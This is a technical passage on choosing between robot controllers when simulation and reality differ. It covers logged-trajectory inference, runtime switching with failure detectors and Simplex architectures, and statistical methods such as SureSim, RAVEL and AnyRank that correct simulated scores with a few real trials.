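| Off-policy classification | Runs with outcomes | A controller's mistakes on recorded data are typical of those it would make itself |
| RACE | Successful runs | Actions close to those in successful recordings also succeed |
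| Task-driven detection | The controller's own trials | Later conditions resemble those in the trials |

VSDR's assumption is plausible when simulation and reality differ mainly in appearance, but much less so when the simulator's friction is a guess. In the two-worlds example, A and B could both have low uncertainty on the photographs, whichever world is real.

A team can also look for a controller that works with both low and high friction. If one succeeds in 75 percent of simulated tests at each level, the team doesn't need to know which level is real. Dynamics randomization is meant to produce such controllers, but a sufficiently robust one may not exist.

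### Why logged trajectories help

A logged trajectory records each state, the action the robot took and the state that followed. Friction affects which state follows an action, so trajectories can differ between the two worlds even when the photographs are the same.

Suppose the team lifts the cube once with a light, fixed grip force. The cube slips 10 percent of the time in the high-friction world and 70 percent of the time in the low-friction one. If the team initially gives the high-friction world a probability of 0.6, a slip lowers this to

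(0.6 × 0.1) / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.7) ≈ 0.18,

and no slip raises it to 0.82. The team should then choose B after a slip and A otherwise, although it has not run either controller.

The recorded actions have to reveal the difference between the two worlds. A log of firm grasps would show the cube following the gripper in both, so it would be no more useful than the photographs. The recorded state must also include the quantity that changes. For example, a log of the arm's joint angles won't show that the cube has slipped.

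Zhang and colleagues tested their transfer metric in simulation by varying the physics. They added delayed and noisy actions, then slack in the motors, wind and a cube that sometimes stuck in the hand. As they added these effects, the controller completed fewer rotations and the model's predictions became worse, so the metric responded to physical changes that a still image doesn't show.

Still, surprise alone may not identify the right controller. If A and B had trained under the same simulated friction, slippery cubes could raise surprise equally for both prediction models, even though only A would drop them. To choose between them, the team could adjust the simulator's friction until the simulation reproduces the logged motion, then test both controllers again.

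### What an answer is worth

When the signals disagree, the team can choose a controller now or run more tests. Suppose A is better than B with probability 0.6, and the gap is 20 percentage points whichever is better. Choosing A has an expected regret of 0.4 × 20 = 8 points, and choosing B has an expected regret of 12, so A is the better choice without more information. A perfect test would eliminate the 8 points of regret, so no test can improve expected performance by more than that.

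Over 10,000 grasps, a success rate 8 points higher means 800 more successful grasps. If each failed grasp takes 30 seconds of a worker's time, knowing for certain which controller is better could save up to 6 hours and 40 minutes. Testing two controllers as thoroughly as Leibovich and colleagues did would take 2 to 2.5 hours of robot time, so the test could be worthwhile if an hour of robot time costs about as much as an hour of the worker's. If the robot will perform only 1,000 grasps, the most the team can save is 40 minutes, so it should deploy A without testing.

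An imperfect test reduces expected regret by less than a perfect one. In the example with the light grip, the team chooses wrongly if the cube slips despite high friction, which has a probability of 0.06, or holds despite low friction, which has a probability of 0.12. This single lift therefore reduces expected regret by 4.4 points per use, from 8 to 0.18 × 20 = 3.6. More photographs would not reduce it, because they look the same whether friction is high or low.

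A test can also provide some information without improving the team's choice. If the cube slipped 40 percent of the time with high friction and 50 percent with low friction, a slip would lower the probability that A is better from 0.6 to about 0.55. The team would choose A whether or not the cube slipped, so a single lift couldn't reduce its regret.

The 0.6 needs a source, such as how often the leader in simulation won in earlier hardware tests on similar tasks. The grasping study doesn't provide this number because it reports correlations across the whole pool, not how often each signal was right when the two disagreed about a pair.

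The size of the performance gap between two controllers matters as much as the probability that one is better. If there is a 60% chance that friction is high and A is 10 points better than B, and a 40% chance that friction is low and A is 40 points worse, then choosing A has an expected regret of 0.4 × 40 = 16 points, while choosing B has an expected regret of 0.6 × 10 = 6 points. The team should then deploy B, even though A is more likely to be the better controller.

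## Switching controllers during operation

A team that can't tell which of two controllers is better can load both onto the robot and make part of the choice during operation. The validation ranking determines which controller runs first, and an uncertainty signal determines when the robot switches to the other. In the two-worlds example, the robot could start with the light, fast grip and switch to the firm one if cubes begin to slip.

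### The control loop

1. Before deployment, the team makes the controller with the best validation score the default, chooses one or two standbys, and sets an alarm threshold for each.
2. At every control step, the robot feeds the current observation to the default, whose action it carries out, and to the standbys, whose actions it ignores.
3. It computes the default's uncertainty signal and compares it with the threshold.
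4. If the signal stays too high, the robot checks whether a standby has a low signal and can work from the current state.
5. If a standby qualifies, it takes over. Otherwise the robot stops or calls a person.
6. The default gets control back once its signal has stayed low for some time.

Step 4 needs a signal for controllers that aren't acting, which limits the choice:

| Signal | Available for a standby? |
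|---|---|
| Activation density, reconstruction error | Yes, from the current image |
| Ensemble disagreement, spread of sampled actions | Yes, with more networks or more samples |
| A dynamics model's surprise | Partly: the model can score the last movement, but the acting controller chose it |
| Agreement between successive plans | Not meaningfully, because the robot doesn't carry out the standby's plans |
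| Failure score learned from a controller's own runs | Yes, but its threshold comes from runs in which that controller was acting |
| Progress on the task | No |

According to *SAFE*, drawing ten action samples instead of one slows the model π0 by a factor of 1.52 and its variant π0-FAST by a factor of 2.21.

Even the signals that need only an image depend on which controller is acting. The default controller's actions determine where the arm is, so the camera image may be unfamiliar to the standby controller. A standby with memory must also receive every observation from the start of the run, or it will take over without any record of what has happened.

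### Simplex, the older engineering form

Control engineers have switched between controllers in this way since the 1990s. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) describes the Simplex architecture, then 20 years old, in which a decision module switches between an unverified advanced controller and a simpler baseline controller. Engineers certify the baseline and the decision module in advance, so the system stays safe even if the advanced controller has bugs.

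Simplex switches controllers based on whether the baseline could still keep the system safe. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines a set of recoverable states such that if the baseline takes over in one of them, the system stays in the set. The decision module must switch to the baseline before the system leaves this set, so it adds a margin for how far the state can change in one time step.

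Suppose a robot drives towards a wall at 1 metre per second, and the baseline can brake at 2 metres per second squared. The robot needs 0.25 metres to stop. But if the decision module checks only every 0.1 seconds, the advanced controller could accelerate at the same rate until the next check. The robot would then cover 0.11 metres, reach 1.2 metres per second and need another 0.36 metres to stop. The module therefore has to switch when the wall is 0.47 metres away.

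*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the baseline doesn't have to do the advanced controller's job. For a grasping arm, it could stop and hold still. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces advance verification of the baseline with checks during operation, so the baseline can be a neural network too. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) uses several backups for a mobile robot and works out during operation where each can safely take over.

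These guarantees require a model of how the system moves and a definition of safety. Nobody can easily define the set of camera images from which a learned controller will still grasp a cube, so systems for such tasks usually use uncertainty signals instead.

### When a weaker agent should yield

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) introduces YRC-Bench, which tests this kind of switching. It pairs a novice, trained on one set of tasks, with an expert that performs well on a harder or unfamiliar set. At each step of a test task, a coordination rule selects which of them acts. The rule can use the novice's internal activations but has no information about the expert, which isn't available until the test.

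The benchmark has 19 simulated environments: three grid mazes, 11 video games and five robot-arm tasks from the CLIPort suite. Each step taken by the expert deducts a fraction α of the expert's average reward per step. If the expert earns 100 points in 50 steps and α is 0.5, each expert step loses one point, so using the expert throughout earns 50 points. Danesh and colleagues average the performance over a range of α.

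They compared several kinds of rule:

- Five confidence rules yield when the novice's action probabilities, or the raw scores behind them, show too little confidence.
- Anomaly rules use Deep SVDD, which trains a network to place familiar inputs close to one point and measures how far a new input lands from it.
- A random rule calls the expert with a fixed probability, tuned in advance.
- Three untuned rules always use the novice, always use the expert, or toss a coin.

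Danesh and colleagues have to set the thresholds without access to the expert or the test tasks, so they simulate the test on the training tasks. Because the novice has mastered these tasks, it stands in for the expert, and a deliberately undertrained copy stands in for the novice. A robotics team could do the same, using a finished controller as the expert and an early checkpoint as the novice.

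The tuned rules beat the untuned ones in 14 of the 19 environments, but no rule came first in more than three. The random rule beat more sophisticated ones in several environments. Confidence rules did significantly better than Deep SVDD in ten environments. That comparison needs checking, because the appendix says the anomaly rule yields when the anomaly score is below the threshold, while the main text says it yields when an input is far from the familiar ones.

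To see how much better a rule could be, Danesh and colleagues trained one by reinforcement learning with the real expert on the test tasks, which would be impossible in the benchmark's setting. On a box-packing task in CLIPort, the worst version of this privileged rule scored 0.83, 13.7 percent higher than the best ordinary rule's 0.73. On the other four CLIPort tasks, the minimum gap ranged from 21 to 40 percent. Ordinary rules came close to the privileged one in only three environments, two of them grid mazes.

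Most of this shortfall arose because a single threshold on one signal was too simple a rule, not because of the simulated test. Choosing thresholds with the real expert and test tasks hardly improved performance in most environments, so the simulated test was already picking nearly the best threshold available. However, Danesh and colleagues excluded environments in which the undertrained novice was a poor imitation of the real one, and they observed that the simulated test worked badly in many of those. Checking how good the imitation is also requires measuring the real novice's performance on the test tasks, which for a robot means real trials.

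Some systems learn their switching thresholds during operation. In *Learning When to Switch*, Tava (2025) used reinforcement learning to adjust when an agent changes between two navigation strategies in simulated mazes, and reports that completion time improved by 23 percent in the smallest mazes and 55 percent in the largest. This approach suits tasks in which a bad switch only wastes time.

### How accurate failure detectors are

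A runtime failure detector computes a score during a run and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. Xu and colleagues train their detector, FAIL-Detect, on successful runs only. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures it catches and the share of successes it doesn't flag, averaged about 76 percent in simulation and 74 percent on a two-armed robot that folded towels and wiped up spills. Guessing would give 50 percent. These averages use whichever score did best in each case, so a team that must choose one score in advance should expect somewhat lower accuracy. The most consistent score took 0.03 to 0.04 seconds per step.

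The detector in *SAFE*, which also learns from failures, takes a controller's internal activations as input. On simulated tasks it had not trained on, it scored a failed run higher than a successful one about 78 percent of the time. The best alternative, which uses distances between activations, did so 74 percent of the time. The spread of ten sampled actions reached 71 percent, and the probabilities that models assign to their own outputs reached at most 62 percent. The *SAFE* detector adds less than a millisecond per step.

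But it needs many labelled runs. The real-robot experiment used 30 successes and 30 failures on each of 13 tasks, or 780 runs of one controller. Each controller has its own activations, so a standby controller would need its own detector.

The time of the alarm also matters, because a standby controller can do little once the cube is on the floor. Most tests record only whether a run failed, not when. For *FailureSpot* (2026), annotators reviewed runs frame by frame and marked when the robot first clearly went wrong, so researchers can test whether an alarm comes in time.

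### Thresholds for whole episodes

A false-alarm rate that looks low for one step can be very high for a whole episode. If each step of a successful run has a 1 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one over 200 independent steps is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87.

The robot would abandon its default controller in 87 percent of the runs that would have succeeded. Even over 20 steps, the length of an attempt in the grasping study, it would do so in 18 percent. To limit false alarms to 5 percent of 200-step episodes, the team would need a false-alarm rate of 0.026 percent per step.

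Consecutive images in a real episode look much alike, so false alarms cluster instead of occurring independently at each step. The average is still two false alarms per episode, but they fall in fewer episodes than they would if steps were independent. The difference depends on how strongly they cluster, so a team can't calculate the share of episodes with a false alarm from the per-step rate alone.

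The team can instead set the threshold from whole episodes, by taking the highest score in each of N successful runs and using the largest of these. If a new successful run comes from the same conditions, the chance that it crosses the threshold is at most 1/(N + 1). Keeping this chance to 5 percent requires 19 successful runs, and keeping it to 1 percent requires 99.

Xu et al. and *SAFE* both use a refinement called functional conformal prediction. The threshold changes during the run because some stages of a task normally produce higher scores than others. At time t it equals μ_t + h_t, where μ_t is the average score of successful runs at that time and h_t is a margin. The margins are wide enough that a new successful run's score stays below the threshold throughout the run with probability at least 1 − α.

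Another remedy is to ignore brief spikes. In *SAFE-CHEM*, Jones, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) studied a simulated laboratory arm controlled by up to 15 networks. A rule-based controller takes over when the networks disagree. They set one threshold at the 90th percentile of disagreement in successful runs, so about one in ten steps in those runs exceeds it. They measured detection with the F1 score, which is high only if a detector catches most failures and most of its alarms are correct. Counting a single step above the threshold as a warning gave an F1 of 0.67, the same score a detector that flags every run would get if half the runs failed. Requiring eight such steps within a window of nine or ten raised the F1 to between 0.87 and 0.91.

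The conformal guarantee limits false alarms but not missed failures, and it holds only if conditions match those of the calibration runs. When Xu and colleagues started real runs with a crumpled towel or a towel of a new colour, thresholds set under ordinary conditions sometimes flagged nearly every success as a failure.

Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, try to prevent this by adding runs with clutter, unfamiliar objects and reworded instructions to *SAFE*'s training and calibration data. *SAFE* then separated failures from successes better in all four settings they tested. For π0 on a real robot, F1 averaged over a range of thresholds rose from 0.41 to 0.54. But flagging every run as a failure would have scored 0.73, because about 58 percent of the runs failed. For π0-FAST, F1 rose from 0.75 to 0.81, just above the 0.77 from flagging every run.

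### When switching pays

Switching after an accurate alarm helps only if the standby is more likely than the default to succeed from that point. Suppose the default succeeds in 800 of 1,000 runs, and a detector catches 75 percent of failures and wrongly flags 25 percent of successes, roughly the accuracy that Xu and colleagues report. The detector flags 350 runs, made up of 150 failures and 200 successes. If left in control, the default would have succeeded in 57 percent of those runs.

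| Default's success rate | Standby's success rate after a handover | Success rate with switching |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 81% |
| 80% | 40% | 74% |
| 50% | 60% | 67.5% |

When the default controller is good, this detector makes almost no difference at best and can easily do harm. It helps much more when the default is weak. The better the default chosen by the validation ranking, the more accurate an alarm must be for switching to improve on it.

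The results in *SAFE-CHEM* fit this pattern. With five networks, switching raised success at picking up and placing an object from 64 to 98 percent. With ten, it raised success at lifting from 93 to 99 percent. But Jones and colleagues don't report how often the rule-based controller succeeds by itself. If it alone would also pick up and place the object 98 percent of the time, the learned controller contributed only speed on that task.

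### Switching back and forth

If the default controller's uncertainty signal hovers around its threshold, control can switch between the default and the standby many times a second. This can cause a collision that either controller alone would have avoided. For example, if the default steers left around an obstacle and the standby steers right, a robot that alternates between them drives straight into it.

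The usual protection against rapid switching is to make returning to a controller harder than leaving it. The robot might hand over when the signal passes the 99th percentile and return only after the signal has stayed below the 80th for two seconds. In traditional Simplex, the baseline keeps control once it has it, as Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) explain in *Neural Simplex Architecture*. That prevents rapid switching, but the robot permanently loses its better controller after a single false alarm. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the advanced controller regains control when the system is safe and stable.

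YRC-Bench would not reveal this hazard in its scores, because its reward charges for the expert's time but not for each switch.

### Handing over in an untested state

A standby controller's validation score comes from runs that it began itself, from ordinary starting positions. After a handover, it must continue from a situation that another controller created, often one that is already going wrong. A standby that succeeds in 80 percent of those validation runs may never have encountered a cube hanging from one corner of the gripper.

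In *SAFE-CHEM*, the switch sometimes came at a bad moment while the arm was lifting an object, and the backup controller tipped the object over. In the hardest task, placing a vial in a rack, vials toppled out of the holder and neither controller could recover them. Other vials sat slightly wrong in the rack without triggering an alarm. Switching still raised the success rate for this task from 42 to 68 percent with 15 networks, but it didn't reduce dropped or tilted vials as it had in the other tasks.

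The team can test handovers in simulation by running the default controller until an alarm, starting the standby from that state, and recording whether the standby succeeds. This gives a separate validation score for each ordered pair of controllers. Three controllers make six pairs, which is manageable, but 60 would make 3,540. The test also depends on the simulator reproducing the kinds of trouble that cause alarms on the real robot, which it may not do.

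For short tasks, it is often simpler to wait until the current attempt ends before switching. If the robot first finishes or abandons its grasp, opens its gripper and returns to its starting position, the standby controller starts in the kind of state its validation covered. The robot may lose one attempt, which matters little unless a failed attempt breaks something.

### When every controller raises an alarm

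A standby controller is useful only if it doesn't fail at the same time as the active one. Suppose three controllers each raise an alarm in 5 percent of runs. If the alarms were independent, all three would occur together in about one run in 8,000. But if all three controllers use the same camera, and someone knocks it in 2 percent of runs and sets off every alarm, all three will occur together in at least one run in 50. Controllers trained on the same randomized simulations will also tend to raise alarms in the same real scenes, because those scenes differ from the training data they share.

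In this case, the robot should stop or use a backup that doesn't depend on the camera. Switching to the standby controller with the lowest anomaly score would be a poor choice, because all the scores may be far outside their calibrated range. A harmless tablecloth could trigger the same alarms and make the robot stop unnecessarily.

### Revising the forecast after a surprise

A robot that has stopped can also simulate the rest of the task again, using what it has learned since it started. *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, by Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, presents such a method for a wheeled robot. Before driving, the robot simulates its route ten times, reports how confident it is of arriving within 60 seconds, and saves the positions it expects to pass through. Every second during the drive, it compares its position with the saved ones, and it repeats the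 simulation only if the difference is surprising.

The surprise index is the forecast probability of an outcome less likely than the one observed. If the forecast puts the robot at 4 metres with a standard deviation of 1 metre and it is at 2 metres, the index is about 0.05. The robot computes the index for each of three coordinates and simulates again if the lowest is below a threshold.

Each check took 0.003 seconds and each new forecast took 46 seconds. A higher threshold triggered more forecasts, which kept the robot's confidence more accurate but used more time. With a threshold of 0.1, at least one of three independent coordinates would trigger a new forecast in 27 percent of checks even if the current forecast were correct. Such a false alarm causes a delay instead of a handover, but 46 seconds is long for a drive that should take at most 60.

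In simulation and on a real robot, the index fell when the robot met an area that slowed it down or an obstacle missing from its model. The method reports the new confidence to a person, who decides whether to take over, and doesn't switch controllers itself. In the only demonstration, that person was one of the researchers.

The same method could choose between controllers by running each one in the updated simulation. Every standby controller would then get a new validation score for the current situation without having to run on the robot. With three controllers and forecasts this slow, the robot would wait more than two minutes for the scores.

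The accuracy of the new forecast also depends on how well the simulator is updated. In these experiments, the robot recognized obstacles and added them to its model, using printed tags in the live tests. If a cube slips because of low friction, the robot can tell from the surprise signal that the forecast was wrong, but rerunning the simulation with the old friction value would produce the same forecast.

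## Correcting the ranking with a few real trials

A team can measure the effect of a simulator error, such as a wrong friction value, without finding its cause. The team runs a controller a few times on the real machine and in simulation from the same starting positions, then corrects the simulated score by the average difference between the real and simulated scores. This works for errors in physics as well as in appearance, but it requires real trials, which teams use anomaly scores to avoid.

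### How many runs a comparison takes

Suppose one controller succeeds 80 percent of the time and another 60 percent. The team accepts a 5 percent risk of declaring the first one better when it isn't, and wants an 80 percent chance of detecting the real difference. Without help from simulation, each controller needs

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.2² ≈ 62 runs.

The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on the normal distribution for the 5 percent risk and the 80 percent chance. The second bracket adds the variances of the two outcomes. At the grasping study's pace, 62 runs take 76 to 95 minutes per controller. It takes 229 runs per controller to tell 80 percent from 70 percent, and 860 to tell 80 percent from 75 percent.

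Larger pools also require more runs per comparison. Sixty controllers form 1,770 pairs. If the team limits the risk of making any mistake to 5 percent and divides that risk equally among the pairs, distinguishing an 80 percent success rate from a 60 percent one takes about 237 runs per controller instead of 62.

### Subtracting the simulator's error

Let f be a controller's simulated score in a scene and Y its real score in the same scene. The team measures both in n scenes and simulates N more, which costs little. The corrected estimate is

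(average of f over the N simulated scenes) + (average of Y − f over the n paired scenes).

Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. If all the scenes are random draws from the same distribution, the simulated scores cancel on average, leaving the real success rate, however bad the simulator is. The simulator's quality affects only the precision of the estimate.

Suppose a controller succeeds in 70 percent of 1,000 simulated scenes. In 50 paired scenes, it succeeds 36 times in simulation and 27 times on the robot. The simulator is 18 points too optimistic in those scenes, so the corrected estimate is 52 percent. Its precision depends on whether simulation and reality succeed in the same scenes:

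| Both succeed | Only simulation | Only the robot | Neither | Standard error | Real runs needed without simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 9 | 0 | 14 | 5.6 points | 79 |
| 25 | 11 | 2 | 12 | 6.9 points | 52 |
| 19 | 17 | 8 | 6 | 9.8 points | 26 |

The 50 real runs alone would give a standard error of 7.0 points. In the second row, simulation and reality agree in 37 of the 50 scenes, but the correction improves precision only as much as two extra real runs would. In the last row, the outcomes are practically unrelated, and the correction reduces precision as much as discarding almost half the real runs would.

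In general, the variance of the corrected estimate is

σ²(Y − f)/n + σ²(f)/N,

compared with σ²(Y)/n for real runs alone. Extra simulation shrinks only the second term. The correction therefore helps only if the difference Y − f varies less than the real score does. If ρ is the correlation between paired scores, this requires ρ > σ(f)/(2σ(Y)), or ρ > 0.5 when simulated and real scores vary equally.

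A simulator can predict success rates well and still miss this threshold. *SceneRig* (2026), which reconstructs simulated scenes from single images, compared simulated and real outcomes for two robot models on five tabletop tasks. Across the ten model-task pairs, simulated and real success rates had a Pearson correlation of 0.92, but individual outcomes matched in only 69 percent of the 100 episodes. With 31 percent disagreement, the variance of Y − f is 0.31 minus the square of the average bias, while the variance of a success-or-failure outcome can't exceed 0.25. With one simulated run per scene, the correction would widen the interval unless the average bias were at least about 25 percentage points.

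### What SureSim saved

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* applies the correction to a real Franka Panda arm, using a method called SureSim. SureSim's confidence intervals are valid for any number of trials and any distribution of scores between 0 and 1. The researchers collected about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a 3D model of each from a single photograph. For the extra simulations, they used more than 2,100 objects from an existing library.

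To make the paired scores agree more closely, they used the same random seed for the controller in the real and simulated runs, and averaged each simulated score over 20 starting positions within a 2-centimetre square around the real starting position. Averaging reduces the effect of chance on the simulated score without requiring more real runs.

The SureSim experiments tested a controller trained only to put a tomato on a plate, and the model π0, fine-tuned on seven objects. Each test used 60 paired trials and 90 percent confidence intervals, and the scores included partial credit for steps such as a successful grasp. The saving in real trials was calculated by computing an interval from real trials alone and adding trials until it was narrower than SureSim's.

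| Test | Correlation of paired scores | Variance of real score | Variance of real minus simulated | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato controller, many objects | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | Over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | Over 20% |
| π0, three starting positions | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | None |

The variances alone suggest larger savings, of 48 and 35 percent in the first two tests, but part of this is lost because the interval has to hold for every possible distribution. In the last test, the researchers left out the hardest starting position, and π0's real score then averaged 0.98. This left almost no variation for simulation to predict, so subtracting the simulation's errors only added noise.

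"Trial" also means different things in these tests. For the tomato controller, each of the 60 paired trials averaged five real runs with one object, so the test needed 300 runs. If a saving of 20 to 25 percent carried over to the comparison of 80 and 60 percent success rates, each controller would need about 47 to 50 runs instead of 62.

The guarantee assumes that the library objects come from the same distribution as the real ones, but the π0 results give some reason to doubt this. With four starting positions, π0's simulated score averaged 0.82 on models of the real objects but 0.77 on the library objects. The corrected estimate is about 0.78, although the real trials averaged 0.825. The paired trials can't show whether the library objects are simply harder, because those objects have no real counterparts in the test.

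A team could limit the effect of a weak simulator by scaling down the simulated scores. With unlimited simulation and the best scaling factor, the variance of the estimate falls to (1 − ρ²)σ²(Y)/n, so even a correlation of 0.3 would reduce the real runs needed by 9 percent. But the team has to estimate the factor from data, and using the same few pairs to estimate the factor and compute the correction can bias the result. The SureSim paper tested a method of this kind, called control variates, on artificial data with a known average. In some tests, its intervals were narrower than SureSim's but missed the true average too often.

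### Correcting the difference between two controllers

To choose between controllers, a team needs the difference between their scores, and the simulator's errors may partly cancel in that difference. Ariq and Ahmad built a selection method called RAVEL on this idea. It works as follows:

1. Rank all the candidates by their performance in the simulator.
2. Run the leader and a challenger in the real environment from the same starting conditions.
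3. Calculate D, the real return minus the simulated return, for each run. Add the average of D_A − D_B to the simulated gap between controllers A and B.
4. Eliminate a controller only if a confidence interval shows that another is better.
5. Stop when one controller remains or the real runs are used up. In the second case, report that the choice is unresolved.

The simulated ranking determines only which controllers to test first. If a team discards a controller based on its simulated score alone, RAVEL's guarantee covers only the shortlist, not the whole pool.

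Matching the starting conditions should make the correction more precise because

Var(D_A − D_B) = Var(D_A) + Var(D_B) − 2Cov(D_A, D_B).

If the simulator overestimates both controllers' performance from a given starting condition, the covariance is positive and the shared error cancels. Ariq and Ahmad tested this with the controllers and learned models from their two ranking experiments, again using a physics simulator in place of a robot. The errors of matched runs had average correlations of only 0.007 and 0.090. Matching changed the standard deviation of the difference by less than 3 percent on either task.

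The learned model ranked these same controllers well, so a good ranking doesn't imply that paired runs will be informative. A ranking depends on each controller's average error. Pairing the runs helps only if the two controllers' errors also rise and fall together from run to run. Two controllers that start in the same position soon move differently, and the simulator then makes different errors for each. On one task, walker-walk, the correlation fell from 0.164 for the controllers that visited the most similar situations to 0.024 for those that visited the least similar.

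Ariq and Ahmad compared RAVEL with successive halving, which uses only real runs and repeatedly drops the worse half of the remaining candidates. The table shows the average normalized regret, where lower is better:

| Method | Real runs | Cheetah-run | Walker-walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned model alone | 0 | 0.0004 | 0.069 |
| RAVEL | 16 | 0.0031 | 0.032 |
| RAVEL | 32 | 0.0031 | 0.019 |
| RAVEL | 64 | 0.0001 | 0.018 |
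| Successive halving | 16 | 0.0144 | 0.036 |
| Successive halving | 32 | 0.0048 | 0.028 |
| Successive halving | 64 | 0.0014 | 0.012 |

On walker-walk, RAVEL beat real-only testing with 16 or 32 real runs but did worse with 64. On cheetah-run, it beat real-only testing at every budget, but with 16 or 32 runs it did worse than the learned model alone. The model's ranking there was almost perfect, so correcting it with a few noisy runs made it worse. Before the experiment, Ariq and Ahmad had set a target of halving the number of real runs. RAVEL saved no runs on cheetah-run and reduced the number by a factor of 1.33 on walker-walk.

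RAVEL also rarely certified a winner. Even with the largest budget, it certified one in only 13.2 percent of cases on cheetah-run and never on walker-walk. Its confidence intervals are extremely conservative because they allow for the widest possible errors in every pair at every stopping time. For 32 controllers scored by success or failure, eight paired tests and 95 percent confidence, the formula gives a margin of about 356 percentage points. Reducing it below 20 points would take roughly 3,800 paired tests. SureSim's intervals are much narrower, partly because they adapt to the variation in the observed scores.

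### Using the prior only to plan the tests

*AnyRank*, from many of the same researchers as SureSim, uses simulation but leaves simulated scores out of the final comparison. Badithela and colleagues limit the probability that the ranking contains any mistake, usually to 10 percent. They use a prior, such as simulated success rates, to divide this error budget among the pairs of controllers. A pair with a larger share needs less evidence to rank.

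Suppose controllers A, B and C succeed 90, 80 and 40 percent of the time in simulation. If d_i is the predicted gap for pair i, its initial share is

α_i = 0.10 × exp(γd_i) / Σ exp(γd_j),

where γ sets how strongly to follow the prior. When real runs settle a comparison, its share passes to the undecided pairs. With γ = 10, the shares change like this:

| Pair | Simulated gap | Initial share | After settling A and C | After settling B and C |
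|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 50 points | 7.2% | settled | settled |
| B and C | 40 points | 2.7% | 9.5% | settled |
| A and B | 10 points | 0.1% | 0.5% | 10% |

The easiest comparison gets the largest share of the budget so that it finishes quickly and frees that share. The standard alternative, the Bonferroni correction, would give each pair a fixed 3.3 percent.

Passing shares on is safe because a correct decision uses up none of the permitted error, and after an incorrect one the ranking already contains a mistake. A bad prior can't raise the error limit, because the initial shares add up to 10 percent whatever the simulator predicts and each test limits its error to its share. If the simulator is wrong about which comparisons are easy, testing takes longer. The team must fix the shares before the first real run, because changing them in response to the results would break the guarantee.

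AnyRank also uses tests that remain valid if the team checks the results after every run and stops at any time. With an ordinary test, repeated checking raises the risk of a false result. When choosing which controller to run next, AnyRank slightly favours those whose undecided comparisons have large shares of the budget. As printed, the rule chooses each controller with probability proportional to the exponential of its largest such share, so with a 10 percent budget, the most favoured controller is at most 11 percent more likely to run next than the least favoured.

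The largest reduction in real runs came with four controllers from the RoboArena benchmark, where AnyRank needed about 50 percent fewer runs than Bonferroni to rank every pair. Its prior came from 20 real runs per controller that Badithela and colleagues kept separate from the test. The version without a prior achieved a similar reduction, so most of the reduction came from reusing the error budget.

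In two experiments with video models as simulators, the prior itself contributed little. For folding a towel, simulated and real performance correlated at 0.89, and the prior reduced the real runs needed from 204 to 195. Following the prior's order completely, one comparison at a time, reduced them to 188. For putting a carrot in a bowl, the correlation was only 0.18, and AnyRank needed 130 runs, slightly more than without a prior. Following the prior completely is risky when two controllers are nearly equal, because the procedure can get stuck on that pair and never reach the others.

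In tests on artificial data, the number of runs needed grew with the number of controllers. With ten controllers, AnyRank settled all 45 pairs in 3,259 runs, compared with 5,191 for Bonferroni. With 20, it took about 57,000 runs to settle 185 of 190 pairs. At the grasping study's pace, that would take more than 1,100 hours. But a team that wants to deploy only one controller can stop once one has outperformed every other serious candidate, without ranking the rest.

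AnyRank compares average scores, which also avoids a mistake that counting wins can cause. Suppose one controller scores 1 in 70 percent of runs and 0 in the rest, while another always scores 0.8 or 0.9. The first wins 70 percent of direct comparisons, although its average is 0.70 and the other's is 0.85. Badithela and colleagues show that Bradley–Terry ranking, which infers each controller's strength from wins and losses, can rank such a controller first even with unlimited data.

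### Giving some real runs more weight

The corrections so far count every real run equally. Chen, Mahboob and Weng, in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (2026), instead give more weight to runs whose outcomes the simulators predict with more confidence. Before each real run, their method does two things:

1. It uses simulated results to predict whether the next real score will be above or below the current estimate.
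2. It places a bet b between 0 and 1 according to its confidence in that prediction.

After the run, the new estimate is Σbx / Σb, where x is the real score in each run and b is the bet on that run. If every bet is 1, this is the ordinary average. The method uses several randomized simulators and gives more weight to those that have predicted well. It keeps an account that grows when predictions are right and shrinks when they are wrong, so steady growth is evidence that the simulators are informative.

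Chen and colleagues prove that the weighted estimate has a lower expected squared error than the ordinary average only if weighting reduces the variance by more than the square of the bias it introduces. Suppose ten runs have a standard deviation of 0.1, ten others have 0.3, and all have an expected score of 0.5. The ordinary average has a standard error of 0.05, and giving the steadier runs nine times the weight reduces it to 0.03. But if the steadier runs have an expected score of 0.6 and the others 0.4, the weighted estimate is 0.08 too high on average, and its typical error rises to 0.085.

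For a grasping robot, the easiest scenes may well be the most predictable ones, so this bias is a concern. It could change a ranking if weighting inflated one controller's score more than another's. Chen and colleagues report that their method, using synthetic distributions unrelated to the robot or its task, estimated the placement accuracy of a real SO-ARM101 arm better than the ordinary average did. The experiment did not test how well the method chooses between controllers.

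### Learning about one controller from another

In *Active Offline Policy Selection*, Konyushkova and colleagues (2021) start with an estimate of each controller's performance from off-policy evaluation, which uses recorded data, and update it with a limited number of real runs. Their method assumes that similar controllers perform similarly, so a run of one also changes the estimates for others. It then tests the controller that looks most promising given its estimate and uncertainty.

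Suppose two controllers each have a prior estimated success rate of 70 percent, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the errors in the two estimates have a correlation of 0.8. The team runs one controller 20 times and it succeeds 10 times, a measured rate of 50 percent with a standard error of about 11 points. That controller's estimate falls to 61 percent, and the other's falls to 63 percent even though the team never ran it. This could save many trials in a pool with many near-duplicate controllers, like the grasping study's.

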